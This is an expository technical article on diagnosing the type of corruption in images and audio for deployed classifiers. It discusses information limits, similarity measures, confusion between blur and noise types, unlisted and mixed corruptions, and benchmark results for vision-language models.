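Consecutive video frames are rarely independent, because if a smooth wall makes one frame look blurrier than it is, it does the same to the next. If every pair of frames has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρ. With ρ at only 0.1, the error is 25% after 25 frames and 22% after 100, and no number of frames brings it below 21%. Waiting for the camera to show a different scene would help more than recording the same one for longer.

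The same problem occurs with medical images. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) studied how to identify why a set of hospital images differs from earlier ones. One of their datasets has four mammograms per examination, two of each breast. They always sampled the four together because treating them as unrelated images can produce too many false alarms.

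Averaging also requires that all the frames have the same corruption. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (Warner and Fellouris, 2022) analyses the task of detecting a change in a data stream and naming its type when nobody knows when the change will come. It measures evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under the true explanation than under a rival one. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, this equals half the squared distance between their averages. A frame with defocus blur therefore provides 4²/2 = 8 units of evidence against "clean" but only 0.5²/2 = 0.125 against "Gaussian blur", 64 times less.

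Evidence about the type builds up slowly, so a few clean frames from before the fault can lead the program to the wrong answer. A clean frame has a measurement near 0, which is closer to the defocus blur average of 4 than to the Gaussian blur average of 4.5, so it counts as evidence for defocus blur. A measurement of x adds (x − 4.25)/2 to the evidence for Gaussian blur. An average frame with Gaussian blur adds 0.125 and an average clean frame subtracts 2.125, so one clean frame cancels 17 blurred ones. If a window of 25 frames contains 20 with Gaussian blur and 5 clean ones, its average measurement is about 3.6, and the program will almost always answer "defocus blur".

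Clean data from before a change can mask the evidence for it, but detection has a simple solution. An algorithm from 1954 called CuSum keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, so old clean data can't drag it down. Warner and Fellouris describe diagnosis as significantly more complex, even with independent observations. Several earlier algorithms implicitly used data from before the change to name its type, and could often get the type wrong unless the change came soon after monitoring began. Warner and Fellouris's algorithm estimates when the change happened and restarts the comparison between types at that point.

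### Counting the information

Naming a type also requires more information than detecting a fault. Choosing among 19 equally likely types takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 bits. Deciding whether an input is corrupted takes 1 bit if half the inputs are corrupted, which is the most a yes-or-no question can take. If only 1% are corrupted, it takes 0.08 bits, because "clean" is nearly always the right answer.

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give this form for K equally likely possibilities:

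P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K,

where I is the information in bits that the answer provides about the truth. If an image provides 2.5 bits about which of 19 corruptions it has, the error rate is at least 1 − 3.5/4.25, or about 18%. No classifier can do better, whatever its size or training, because processing the image can't add information about the type.

The inequality comes from dividing the remaining uncertainty into two questions. One is whether the answer is wrong, which has an uncertainty of at most 1 bit. The other arises only when it is wrong, and asks which of the other K − 1 types is correct. Together they can't account for less than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the answer:

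remaining uncertainty ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(K − 1),

where P is the error rate and H₂(P) is the uncertainty of the first question. The simple form rounds H₂(P) up to 1 bit. Solving the exact form for 2.5 bits, which leaves 1.75 bits of uncertainty, gives a minimum error rate of 23%.

A shortlist needs less information than a single answer. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for answers that only have to be close to the truth, and it applies when the true type must be among three candidates. With the same 2.5 bits, the minimum error rate falls from 23% to 1.7%. An image may therefore contain enough information for a useful shortlist even when it contains too little for a reliable single answer.

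The inequality also gives the minimum information a classifier must have had to reach a given accuracy. The conventional network correctly named 85% of the severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, so it must have received at least 3.0 of the 4.25 bits from the base model's features. The features may contain more information than the network used.

Several frames can provide information that one lacks, but n independent frames provide at most n times the information of one. If each frame provides half a bit, naming one of 19 types with a 5% error rate takes at least seven frames. It may take many more, since frames often repeat the same information.

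### Why a single anomaly score is not enough

An anomaly score can flag a faulty input, but it can't distinguish noise from blur if both score 0.7. Distinguishing them requires measurements that respond differently to each.

Scott, Luo and Ho measured such a difference in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026), which studied federated learning, where several devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. They simulated ten devices, each with a share of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They corrupted 20% to 60% of the examples on two to eight of the devices. In some runs they added Gaussian noise to the images, and in others they left the images alone but replaced the labels with random wrong ones.

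They then compared several scores on each example. One was the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over 20 runs with random parts of the network switched off. Another was the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the supplied label. The figures below are AUROCs for separating damaged from intact examples on the same device, averaged over all settings.

| Score | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Noise, SVHN | Wrong label, CIFAR-10 | Wrong label, SVHN |
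|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Entropy does not depend on the supplied label, so a wrong label doesn't directly change it. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a ship a probability of 0.9 for "ship" and 0.01 for "frog". If someone has labelled it "frog", the entropy stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6. The model can remain confident because the wrong labels are random and spread over many classes, so "ship" is still the most common label for ships in the training data. Scott and colleagues note that this could change if every wrong label for a ship were "frog".

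Neither loss nor entropy alone identifies the cause. A high loss, for example, could come from noise or a wrong label. A high loss with ordinary entropy suggests a wrong label, while a rise in both suggests noise. Scott and colleagues did not build or test a rule based on this pattern, and they never combined noise and wrong labels in one run. With AUROCs below 0.7 for noise, such a rule would often misjudge individual images.

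This result carries over only partly to a deployed classifier, because a wrong label is not a corruption of the input and a device in the field has no supplied labels from which to compute a loss. But it shows that the choice of score can hide the more harmful problem. At worst, wrong labels cut the trained model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 69.7% to 31.1%, while noise changed it by less than 1.5 percentage points.

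Roschewitz and colleagues built a rule that uses two signals to distinguish a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images themselves, such as one caused by a new scanner. The rule needs no labels for the new images. One signal compares the base model's outputs on new and old images, and the other compares features from a separate network trained without labels. Comparing outputs was better for detecting changes in disease rates, but it detected at most a quarter of the scanner changes in sets of 250 mammography examinations. Most of the feature comparisons detected at least 80% of those changes.

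To name the type of change, the method estimates the new disease rate and resamples the old images to match it. If the features then agree, it attributes the whole change to the disease rate. If they still differ, the images have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs shows whether the disease rate changed as well. The method correctly identified a change in disease rates 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It can't tell a new scanner from a different mix of patients, because both change the images.

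More measurements don't help tell two faults apart if both faults affect every measurement in the same way. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for machines. No fixed weighted sum of the sensor readings can isolate a fault perfectly at a given moment if the pattern that fault produces in the readings overlaps with the patterns that the other faults can produce at that moment.

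### When naming is easier

The merging argument fails if the identifier has no clean option. Take one measurement with a standard deviation of 1 again, such as the amount of fine detail in an image compared with a typical clean one. Clean images average 0. Type A, a trace of noise, raises the average to 0.5, and type B, a strong blur, lowers it to −4. Half the images are clean, a quarter have type A, and a quarter have type B.

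Among corrupted images, telling type A from type B is easy. Their averages are 4.5 apart, so a threshold halfway between them gives an error rate of about 1%. Detecting corruption is much harder because images with type A look almost clean. Even the best detector misses 87% of them and misclassifies about 26% of all images.

Adding "clean" to the identifier's options raises its error rate to 25.9%, just above the detector's 25.8%. The difficulty of telling type A from clean inputs now affects both tasks.

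Naming was easier in this example because the two types were far apart while one of them was close to clean. In the example with two blurs, both types were far from clean but close to each other. A list of corruptions can include both situations, so whether naming is harder than noticing a fault may depend on the pair of types.

Unequal training creates a second exception. Suppose a network produces 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images. Noise raises the first feature by 4, and blur raises the second by 4. A classifier trained on both types can compare these two features, and it confuses the types in only 0.2% of corrupted images.

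A detector trained only on clean images has no information about which features matter for detecting corruption. It might add up the squares of all 100 features. For clean images, this sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Either corruption raises the average only to 116. If half the images are clean, the best threshold misclassifies about 30% of all images. A detector trained on examples of both corruptions would misclassify about 3%, so most of the first detector's errors come from its lack of corrupted examples.

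Real detectors can also gain a lot from a few examples. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary classifiers to separate one class of ImageNet photographs from random other images. A classifier trained with only 256 of the other images beat the best specialised methods of the time, and one trained with a single well-chosen image reached an AUROC of 0.793.

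Those tests used unfamiliar objects, which differ from the normal class more obviously than a slightly blurred photograph does. Examples helped less when the anomalies were subtle. Random photographs, for instance, were not very useful for finding defects in manufactured goods. With fewer than 32 examples, or with uninformative ones, methods that learn a compact description of the normal class did better than ordinary classifiers.

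Both exceptions affect comparisons between published results. Ghanathe and Wilton trained and tested their identifier on the strongest corruptions, with no option to label an input clean, while many detectors had to find mild corruptions without training on corrupted examples. The studies also use different measures, so the identifier's higher figures are not evidence that naming is easier. A fair comparison would train both models on the same clean and corrupted images, include a clean option, and count errors on the same test set.

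Even under equal conditions, naming a fault is not always harder than detecting it. *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) considers networks of connected components in which one link may fail. It shows that, for almost all connection strengths, any sensor placement that can detect every single-link failure can also tell those failures apart. Naming the failed link then requires no extra sensors, although with noisy readings it could still take longer or produce more errors.

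## Which corruptions are mistaken for one another?

Classifiers mostly confuse corruptions that change an input in similar ways, such as two kinds of blur or several kinds of noise. These confusions limit how accurately any classifier can identify the type of corruption, but they matter less when the confused types need the same repair.

### Effects that are alike

Gaussian blur and defocus blur both replace each pixel with an average of its surroundings. In Gaussian blur, the weights fall gradually with distance. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) modelled defocus as an even average over a disk, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into the shape of its opening.

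A disk with a radius of 2 pixels spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The two blurs treat coarse detail almost identically:

| Stripes repeat every | Amplitude left by Gaussian blur | Amplitude left by defocus blur |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 82% | 82% |
| 5 pixels | 45% | 39% |
| 2 pixels | under 1% | 7% |

The largest relative difference is in the finest stripes, where most photographs have little detail to begin with.

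Gaussian noise and shot noise differ in how their strength varies with brightness. On an evenly grey patch, every pixel has the same original brightness, so shot noise has the same strength everywhere and can look just like Gaussian noise. Telling them apart requires an image with both dark and bright areas.

*Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* describes a way to measure this. If the noise variance is proportional to xᵞ, where x is brightness, then γ is 0 for Gaussian noise, 1 for shot noise and 2 for speckle noise. The method sorts pixels into eight brightness bands and fits a line to the logarithm of the variance across them. The slope of this line is proportional to γ. Using the slope and 12 other statistics, a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly identified 97% of images with Gaussian noise, 91% with shot noise and 85% with speckle noise. It chose from four types,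 and its labelled examples did not include the noise strengths in the test images. The photographs were 256×256 pixels, though, and a CIFAR-10 image has only one sixty-fourth as many pixels from which to estimate the slope.

Several audio effects also resemble one another. Air absorption, a low-pass filter and a high shelf filter with negative gain all weaken high frequencies. They differ in how steeply the loss increases with frequency, which may be hard to see in a spectrogram with only ten values per time step.

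### The similarity tables in DEBUG-HD

Ghanathe and Wilton used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare every pair of types, as well as clean inputs with corrupted ones. Each comparison was between versions of the same images or clips, and it appears twice in their tables, once in each order:

| Pair | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10-C** | | |
| Defocus blur and Gaussian blur | 0.98 | 0.98 |
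| Clean and changed brightness | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Defocus blur and pixelation | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise and JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian noise and shot noise | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| **Speech** | | |
| Clean and time mask | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Clean and low shelf filter | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| High shelf and low shelf filters | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Air absorption and low-pass filter | 0.84 | 0.82 |

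Ghanathe and Wilton count any similarity above 0.75 as high. Only 3 of the 171 pairs of image corruptions exceed that threshold, compared with about 15 of the 66 pairs of audio effects. They use this difference as evidence that similarity between effects helps explain the low accuracy on speech.

This explanation is plausible for the weakest effects. If two filters barely change a clip, both versions will resemble the original and each other, leaving little evidence of which filter was used. The shortlists also fit this explanation. On speech, when DEBUG-HD's first answer is wrong, its second is usually wrong too. If the confusions came in isolated pairs, the second answer would usually be right, so the errors probably spread across a larger group of weak effects.

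### Similar pictures and similar evidence

As a general guide to confusion, however, SSIM has a serious flaw. It compares two pictures point by point, while a corruption classifier looks for traces that many different pictures share. For two small patches a and b, leaving out some constants that prevent division by zero,

SSIM = [2μₐμ_b/(μₐ² + μ_b²)] × [2σₐ_b/(σₐ² + σ_b²)],

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₐ_b is the covariance between the patches. The final score averages this over the whole image.

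Suppose the original patch has a standard deviation of 0.10, and we make two copies with independent noise of standard deviation 0.15. Because the noise is independent, only the original content contributes to the covariance. The second factor is 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.31, and the first is close to 1. The table shows about the same similarity between Gaussian noise and shot noise, but two random draws of the same Gaussian noise would also score 0.31. In the tables, every type has a similarity of 1.00 with itself, presumably because each image was compared with itself and not with a second draw.

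Most errors of Rezaei and Norouzzadeh's Fourier-based classifier were between similar corruptions, such as the different types of noise, whose average spectra are almost identical. This is evidence against a literal reading of the table, which implies that Gaussian noise is easier to confuse with JPEG compression than with shot noise.

A corruption may also be easy to identify even when its similarity score is high. Raising a patch's average brightness from 0.4 to 0.7 without changing its detail gives an SSIM of 0.86, but such a large change may be easy to name. A time mask leaves most of a clip untouched, so the masked clip scores 0.95 against the clean version. But real recordings nearly always have some background noise, so complete silence in the middle of a word could reveal the mask.

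SSIM should not depend on which clip comes first, but in the speech table, Gaussian noise and the time mask score 0.69 in one order and 0.29 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference. All 12 comparisons with the time mask score higher in the same order, which suggests a systematic cause, such as the way the program scaled the values, rather than random sampling.

A confusion matrix is a better guide because it records the classifier's actual errors. Each row is a true type, each column is a predicted type, and each entry is the share of inputs of the row's type that the classifier labeled as the column's type. *DEBUG-HD* doesn't include one, so its tables can only suggest which types its classifier confuses.

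A confusion matrix describes only one classifier and one list of corruption types. In the matrix in *No-Reference Color Image Quality Assessment* (2018), the classifier rarely confused white noise with any other type, but it had more trouble separating Gaussian blur and JPEG 2000 compression from other types. The test images contained no other kind of noise that it could have confused with white noise.

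A classifier's accuracy also depends on the noise strengths in its training set. In *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification*, a neural network correctly named the noise type in over 99% of new images when the noise was at a strength used in training. For Gaussian noise at a strength between two of the training strengths, accuracy fell to 39.7%.

### Other measures of similarity

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compared image changes by their average effect on a network's features. For a change t, they computed

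f(t) = average of [features of t(x) − features of x]

over a fixed set of images x. The distance between f(t) for two changes measures how differently they affect the network. Averaging removes most of the influence of individual pictures and random grains, so two draws of the same noise come out close together, as they should.

They used this distance to study how well training on one kind of altered image prepares a network for another. In most cases, the closer the training images came to a corruption, the fewer errors the network made on it. Frosted glass blur behaved more like noise than like the other blurs in its benchmark family, probably because it shuffles pixels at random.

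The measure worked poorly for brightness, and it put impulse noise far from a new corruption that Mintun and colleagues consider conceptually similar. It also uses the network's last hidden layer, which may have lost traces of the corruption that earlier layers still contain. Because it compares only averages, it ignores how much the features vary from image to image. Two corruption types with different averages can still overlap so much that a classifier often confuses them.

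Another approach is to test whether training a network on one corruption helps it handle another. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) trained one network on clean images only and, for each corruption, another network with that corruption added to its training images. They defined robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

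Suppose the ordinary network has a robustness of 0.50 on each of two corruptions, and training on either one raises robustness on that corruption by 0.40, to 0.90. If training on the first also raises robustness on the second to 0.82, it provides 0.32/0.40 = 80% of the gain from training on the second directly. If training on the second raises robustness on the first to 0.74, it provides 0.24/0.40 = 60% of the corresponding gain. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, 0.70.

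The noises in ImageNet-C had high overlapping scores with one another, but noises and blurs also overlapped significantly with each other and with pixelation and JPEG compression, even though a classifier can usually tell noise from blur. A high overlapping score therefore means that the same remedy may work for both corruptions, but it is little guide to whether a classifier will confuse them.

In a second paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici used these scores to sort 40 corruptions into six groups. They then measured how much accuracy 21 other networks lost on each corruption. Across the networks, the losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same group and 0.10 if they were in different groups.

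### A ceiling on accuracy

If some types are impossible to tell apart, we can calculate the best accuracy any classifier could reach. Suppose K equally likely types fall into G groups, and nothing in an input distinguishes the members of a group. In a group of n types, even a perfect classifier can only guess which member is correct, so it is right 1/n of the time. The group accounts for n/K of all inputs, so it contributes (n/K) × (1/n) = 1/K to the accuracy. Adding up the G groups gives a maximum accuracy of G/K.

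Suppose that, of the 19 types in CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian, shot and speckle noise are indistinguishable from one another, as are defocus and Gaussian blur. The other 14 types each form their own group, so there are 16 groups and accuracy can be at most 16/19, or 84%. This maximum is higher if the classifier may give k answers, because a group of n types then contributes min(k, n)/K, where K is the total number of types. It rises to 18/19, or 95%, with two answers and to 100% with three.

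This calculation illustrates the limit but does not establish it for CIFAR-10-C. The conventional network in *DEBUG-HD* reached 85%, slightly above the calculated limit. If the types were equally common in that test, the five types can't all have been indistinguishable in the way the calculation assumes.

The highest achievable accuracy also changes when some types are more common than others. If defocus blur occurs nine times as often as Gaussian blur, a classifier that answers "defocus" for both is right on 90% of those images.

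### Dropping, merging or listing types

Ghanathe and Wilton recommend using the similarity tables to decide which types to drop, for example by keeping only one of the two similar blurs. Accuracy rose to 0.79 when they shortened the CIFAR-10 list to 12 types, but they don't name the types they kept.

That figure excludes every input whose type was dropped. If all 19 types remain equally common in use, the smaller classifier identifies the exact type for only 50% of inputs (0.79 × 12/19). Dropping types also saves very little memory, because the projection uses most of the memory.

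Ghanathe and Wilton argue that the loss of coverage may not matter. If Gaussian blur is missing from the list, the classifier may label it "defocus blur", and a developer who retrains the base model on defocus blur will also improve it on Gaussian blur. They say they confirmed this improvement experimentally, but give no figures.

Vasiljevic and colleagues' results support the idea for some blurs but not others. They retrained an image classifier on a mixture of sharp and strongly defocused photographs, then measured how often the correct class was among its five best guesses. This rate rose from 69.0% to 79.6% on photographs with camera shake, but fell from 83.3% to 80.6% on those with horizontal motion blur. Retraining on camera shake instead helped with both defocus and horizontal motion. A developer who drops a type should therefore check that the remedy for the remaining type also works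 on the dropped one.

Merging similar types is usually safer than dropping them, because the classifier still trains on examples of each. Suppose it gives defocus blur a probability of 0.3, Gaussian blur 0.3 and pixelation 0.4. It would answer pixelation, but if the two blurs shared a label, their combined probability would be 0.6 and it would answer "blur". DEBUG-HD outputs distances instead of probabilities, but it could keep a separate vector for each blur and report "blur" whenever either was closest.

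Merging classes always makes accuracy look better, and it would reach 100% if only one class remained. *CLaP* (2025), a method for finding distinct states in sensor recordings, also merges classes that its classifier confuses. To decide when to stop merging, it uses a score that accounts for how well random guessing would do with the remaining classes.

In practice, a diagnosis doesn't need to distinguish corruptions that have the same remedy. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh argue that their classifier doesn't need to distinguish the noises accurately, because the correction for one also helps with the others. *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* found that an image's nearest neighbour had the same type and strength of noise only 60% of the time, but the same noise filter worked best for both in 83% to 89% of cases. With random matching, the best filter would have been the same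 in 65% to 69% of cases, since a few filters work best for many kinds of noise.

Groups based on names or causes can be too broad for this purpose. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) puts Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise in one group. But impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, works much better on it than most other filters do. In one example from the denoising study, using the median filter instead of the best all-round filter cut the squared error to about a quarter.

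If a technician will make the final decision, a shortlist keeps more information than a merged label. Its length can vary, so an image with obvious motion blur might get one label and a grainy image three. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) describes classifiers that return every plausible label, keeping the lists as short as possible while limiting how often they omit the true label. Dropping a corruption type makes most sense when it can't occur where the device operates, such as snow in front of an indoor camera.

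## What happens with unlisted, mixed and real-world corruptions?

A corruption classifier can output only the types on its list. If it was trained on 15 types that don't include a cracked lens, it will still label an image from a cracked lens as one of those 15. Outside a benchmark, an input can also have several corruptions at once, and even a correct label may not show what caused the damage.

### Refusing to answer

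One remedy is a reject option, which lets the classifier label an input "unknown" when no listed type fits. Rejecting an input whenever the classifier's highest probability is low works for inputs that fall between two types, but it can fail for inputs far from every type.

Suppose a program has to choose between noise and blur by measuring the fine detail in an image, relative to a typical clean one. Noisy images average 4 and blurred images average −4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An image at 0 gets a probability of 0.5 for each type, so the program would reject it. But an image at −10 gets a probability of blur even closer to 1 than a typical blurred image does, although it is six standard deviations from the average for blur.

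A limit on the distance to the nearest type would reject both images. With a limit of three standard deviations, the program would also reject about 0.3% of images that have a listed type. The image at −10 might be blurred more strongly than any training image, in which case "blur" would have been right. No distance limit can catch an unlisted corruption that produces a measurement near −4.

DEBUG-HD could use the same idea by giving no answer when even the nearest class vector differs from the input's vector in too many places.

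An engineer who gets the answer "unknown" knows that the list is incomplete, but not what to repair. Clustering can help. The program stores the features of rejected inputs and groups similar ones. If hundreds form a tight group, they probably share one unlisted corruption, and a person can examine a few and name it.

### Matching an unlisted corruption to a known one

Another remedy is to find the listed type that most resembles the unlisted one and treat the input accordingly. Rifat, Ashdown and Restuccia (2024), in *DARDA*, built such a system for small devices and presented it at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025. It has four steps:

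1. Divide the image into blocks of 2×2 pixels. Averaging the two pixels on one diagonal of each block gives one half-size copy, and averaging the other diagonal gives another.
2. A small network estimates what to subtract from one copy to obtain the other.
3. A second network turns this estimate into 128 numbers, called a signature. Training brings signatures of the same corruption type together and moves those of different types apart.
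4. The system compares the signature with the average signature of each known type and picks the closest.

Because neighbouring pixels are usually alike, the two copies show nearly the same content, but with independent noise. The network can't predict the noise in one copy from the other, so it makes the smallest error by subtracting an estimate of the first copy's noise and leaving the content alone.

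Rifat and colleagues prove this for independent noise that averages to zero. The proof doesn't cover blur, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the evidence for other corruptions comes from experiments.

They trained the system on the 15 main benchmark types, fine-tuning a version of part of the base model for each, and tested it on the four extra types at the highest severity. The table shows the accuracy of four of these versions on CIFAR-10, with the version the system matched to each unlisted type in bold.

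| Unlisted type | JPEG version | Frosted-glass version | Shot-noise version | Brightness version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | **84.0%** | 72.5% | 78.0% | 83.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 64.3% | **79.4%** | 39.4% | 52.8% |
| Speckle noise | 78.1% | 56.0% | **83.8%** | 66.7% |
| Saturation | 84.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% | **85.6%** |

The matched version was the best of the four in every row. The choice of version mattered most for Gaussian blur, where the shot-noise version was 40 percentage points worse. It hardly mattered for spatter, where the brightness version did almost as well as the JPEG one.

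The matches are less convincing as diagnoses. Shot noise is a reasonable answer for speckle noise, but spatter, which imitates splashes on the lens, was matched to JPEG compression. An engineer who read that would check the software instead of wiping the lens. The match for Gaussian blur is also odd, because the closest signature was that of frosted glass even though defocus blur, which looks almost identical, was among the 15 known types. The table has no column for the defocus version, which might have scored higher than 79.4%.

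After the match and some further adaptation, DARDA was 10.4% more accurate on the unlisted types on CIFAR-10, and 5.7% more accurate on CIFAR-100, than the best of five earlier adaptation methods. It also used less energy than the closest of them. When Rifat and colleagues computed signatures directly from the damaged images, without first separating the damage from the content, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 16.3% to 36.7%.

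Each of the four test types resembles at least one of the 15 known types, so this was a fairly easy test of unlisted corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created a harder set, ImageNet-C-bar, by using an algorithm to select ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

Clustering the signatures might also help to discover new corruption types. In a two-dimensional plot, images with the same unlisted corruption lay close together, although the groups for spatter and saturation overlapped. Signatures computed from the raw images formed much looser groups.

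### Several corruptions at once

A photograph taken in a dim room may be dark, noisy and slightly out of focus, but a classifier that outputs one label can identify only one of these problems. Giving every combination its own label quickly becomes impractical, since 15 types that can each be present or absent give 32,768 combinations, ignoring severity.

In their smart-glasses study, Corti and colleagues treated a mixture of corruptions as a chain of four stages, roughly in the order that damage occurs in a camera. Each stage has at most one corruption, at one of two severities, and the classifier makes a separate prediction for each stage.

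| Stage | Possible corruptions | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Brightness | 3 |
| Blur | Defocus blur, Gaussian blur | 5 |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse noise | 9 |
| Digital | Saturation, pixelation, contrast | 7 |

The possible answers for each stage include "no corruption". Multiplying the number of answers for the four stages gives 945, which is also the number of mixtures in the training set, so training covered every combination the chain allows. The classifier needs only 24 outputs to describe them all.

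The glasses summarise the frequencies in a camera frame as a short list of numbers, called a descriptor, and send that instead of the picture to a phone or another nearby computer. A classifier on the computer identifies the mixture of corruptions. The computer then applies the same mixture to clean, labelled photographs it already has, retrains a small part of a copy of the base model on them, and sends the updated part back to the glasses.

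Corti and colleagues tried three descriptors, all computed from the image's red channel. The first averages the spectrum over rings around zero frequency, which discards the direction of the stripes. The second describes the frequencies in blocks of 8×8 pixels, as JPEG compression does. The third uses wavelets, which measure detail at several scales. The block descriptor worked best on ImageNet and takes 708 bytes, about 1/213 the size of the raw frame.

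Sending descriptors also protects privacy, though not completely. In a separate test, a classifier that saw only a descriptor identified whether a person was in view with at most 58.5% accuracy, averaged over images with and without people, compared with 50% for guessing.

The corruption classifier's training data came from applying all 945 mixtures to 1,000 photographs. Its test data came from applying 63 of the same mixtures to other photographs, so only the photographs were new to the classifier.

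The classifier's answers were unstable. Corti and colleagues trained three classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices during training. When they shrank the frames to 28×28 pixels, all three named the same mixture in 4% of cases, compared with 59% at 224×224 pixels.

When the three classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least a third of the disagreement rate, or 14% at 224 pixels and 32% at 28. The real error rates may be much higher, because several classifiers can be wrong at once, including when they agree. But naming the whole mixture is a demanding test. If agreement were equally likely at each stage and independent between stages, 59% agreement overall would mean about 88% per stage.

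These errors did surprisingly little harm to the repair at 224 pixels. Without adaptation, one base model classified 38.0% of the corrupted images correctly. Adapting it with the true mixture raised this to 60.9%, and adapting it with the predicted mixture raised it to 59.3%, which is 93% of the gain from the true mixture. With the same block descriptor, the figures for the other two base models were 93% and 95%. A likely reason is that the wrong mixtures often changed similar frequencies to the true ones, so training on them had much the same effect.

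A rough diagnosis can be good enough for repair, but the results were worse at 28 pixels, where some wrong diagnoses left the base model less accurate than it was without adaptation.

Accuracy after adaptation depended more on the choice of frame than on the choice of classifier. At 224 pixels, its standard deviation was 2.5 percentage points between frames with the same mixture, compared with 0.7 points between classifiers. Combining descriptors from several frames might therefore help more than improving the classifier.

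The method also worked for other tasks, recovering 82% of the available gain for a model that detects whether a person is in view and 94% to 98% for two models that locate objects.

Replacing the block descriptor with statistics from the base model's first layers raised accuracy by another 0.67 points on average, but computing them takes about 100 times as many operations. Accuracy was 5.1 points lower with the features just before the output than with the early ones.

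The chain does not include fog or motion blur. The classifier would assign each to the mixture with the most similar descriptor. Corti and colleagues expect this to help if that mixture affects similar frequencies to the corruption and to do harm otherwise, but they did not test it. Leaving out motion blur is a serious gap for smart glasses, because the wearer's head is often moving.

The process is also too slow for brief disturbances. One adaptation for the person detector took about 85 seconds with a laptop as the nearby computer and about five minutes on a phone. That may be acceptable for a long walk at dusk, but a passing cloud would be gone before the adaptation finished.

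### Asking image-and-text models

A model trained on millions of captioned photographs might recognise corruptions without being specifically trained to, since captions sometimes mention fog or blur. Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested this in *Uniformity First* using CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They compared each corrupted ImageNet photograph with 15 phrases of the form "a photo corrupted by fog" and took the best match as CLIP's answer.

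| Family | Share of images named correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 30.3%, shot 0.7%, impulse 0.2% |
| Blur | Motion 75.6%, defocus 68.8%, frosted glass 11.1%, zoom 2.6% |
| Weather | Fog 79.0%, frost 49.2%, snow 7.3%, brightness 3.4% |
| Digital | Elastic 18.9%, pixelation 8.6%, JPEG 1.3%, contrast 0.4% |

Overall accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Six types scored below 6.7%, so CLIP must have consistently given them other names. Vocabulary may be part of the problem, since people often write "fog" or "motion blur" in a caption, but few would describe a grainy photograph as having "shot noise".

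The high scores also need some caution, because the accuracy for one corruption doesn't count other images wrongly given the same label. If CLIP labelled most pale images "fog", it would score well on fog while mislabelling many others. Adachi and colleagues also used only one version of CLIP and one wording for the prompts.

Newer models that process images and text do better, at least on an easier test. *DistortBench* gave 18 of them a damaged photograph and four possible answers, each combining a type with a severity. Of the three wrong answers, one had only the severity wrong, one had only the type wrong, and one had both wrong. A model that always recognised the type but guessed the severity would therefore score 50%.

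The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 photographs. Where at least two of them agreed, their majority answer was correct 65.7% of the time. Most of their errors were about severity. They chose an answer with the right type 83.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because two of the four answers had the right type.

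On average, the models scored 67% on Gaussian blur and 66% on impulse noise, but only 26% on the marks left by noise-removal software. People scored 83% on those marks, but that figure comes from only a handful of images because the 256 photographs covered 27 types.

Models that reasoned step by step before answering usually did worse than versions of the same models that answered directly. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38% on the mildest damage to 73% on the most severe. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may score higher.

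Mixtures are much harder for such models. *Q-Doc* (2025) tested them on images of documents with one or more kinds of damage. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision identified a single kind correctly in 34% of cases, but identified the full set of several kinds correctly in only 16%. An answer counted as wrong if it missed one kind or added an extra one. Under such strict scoring, even a model that recognised each of three kinds independently 70% of the time would get the full set right in only 34% of cases.

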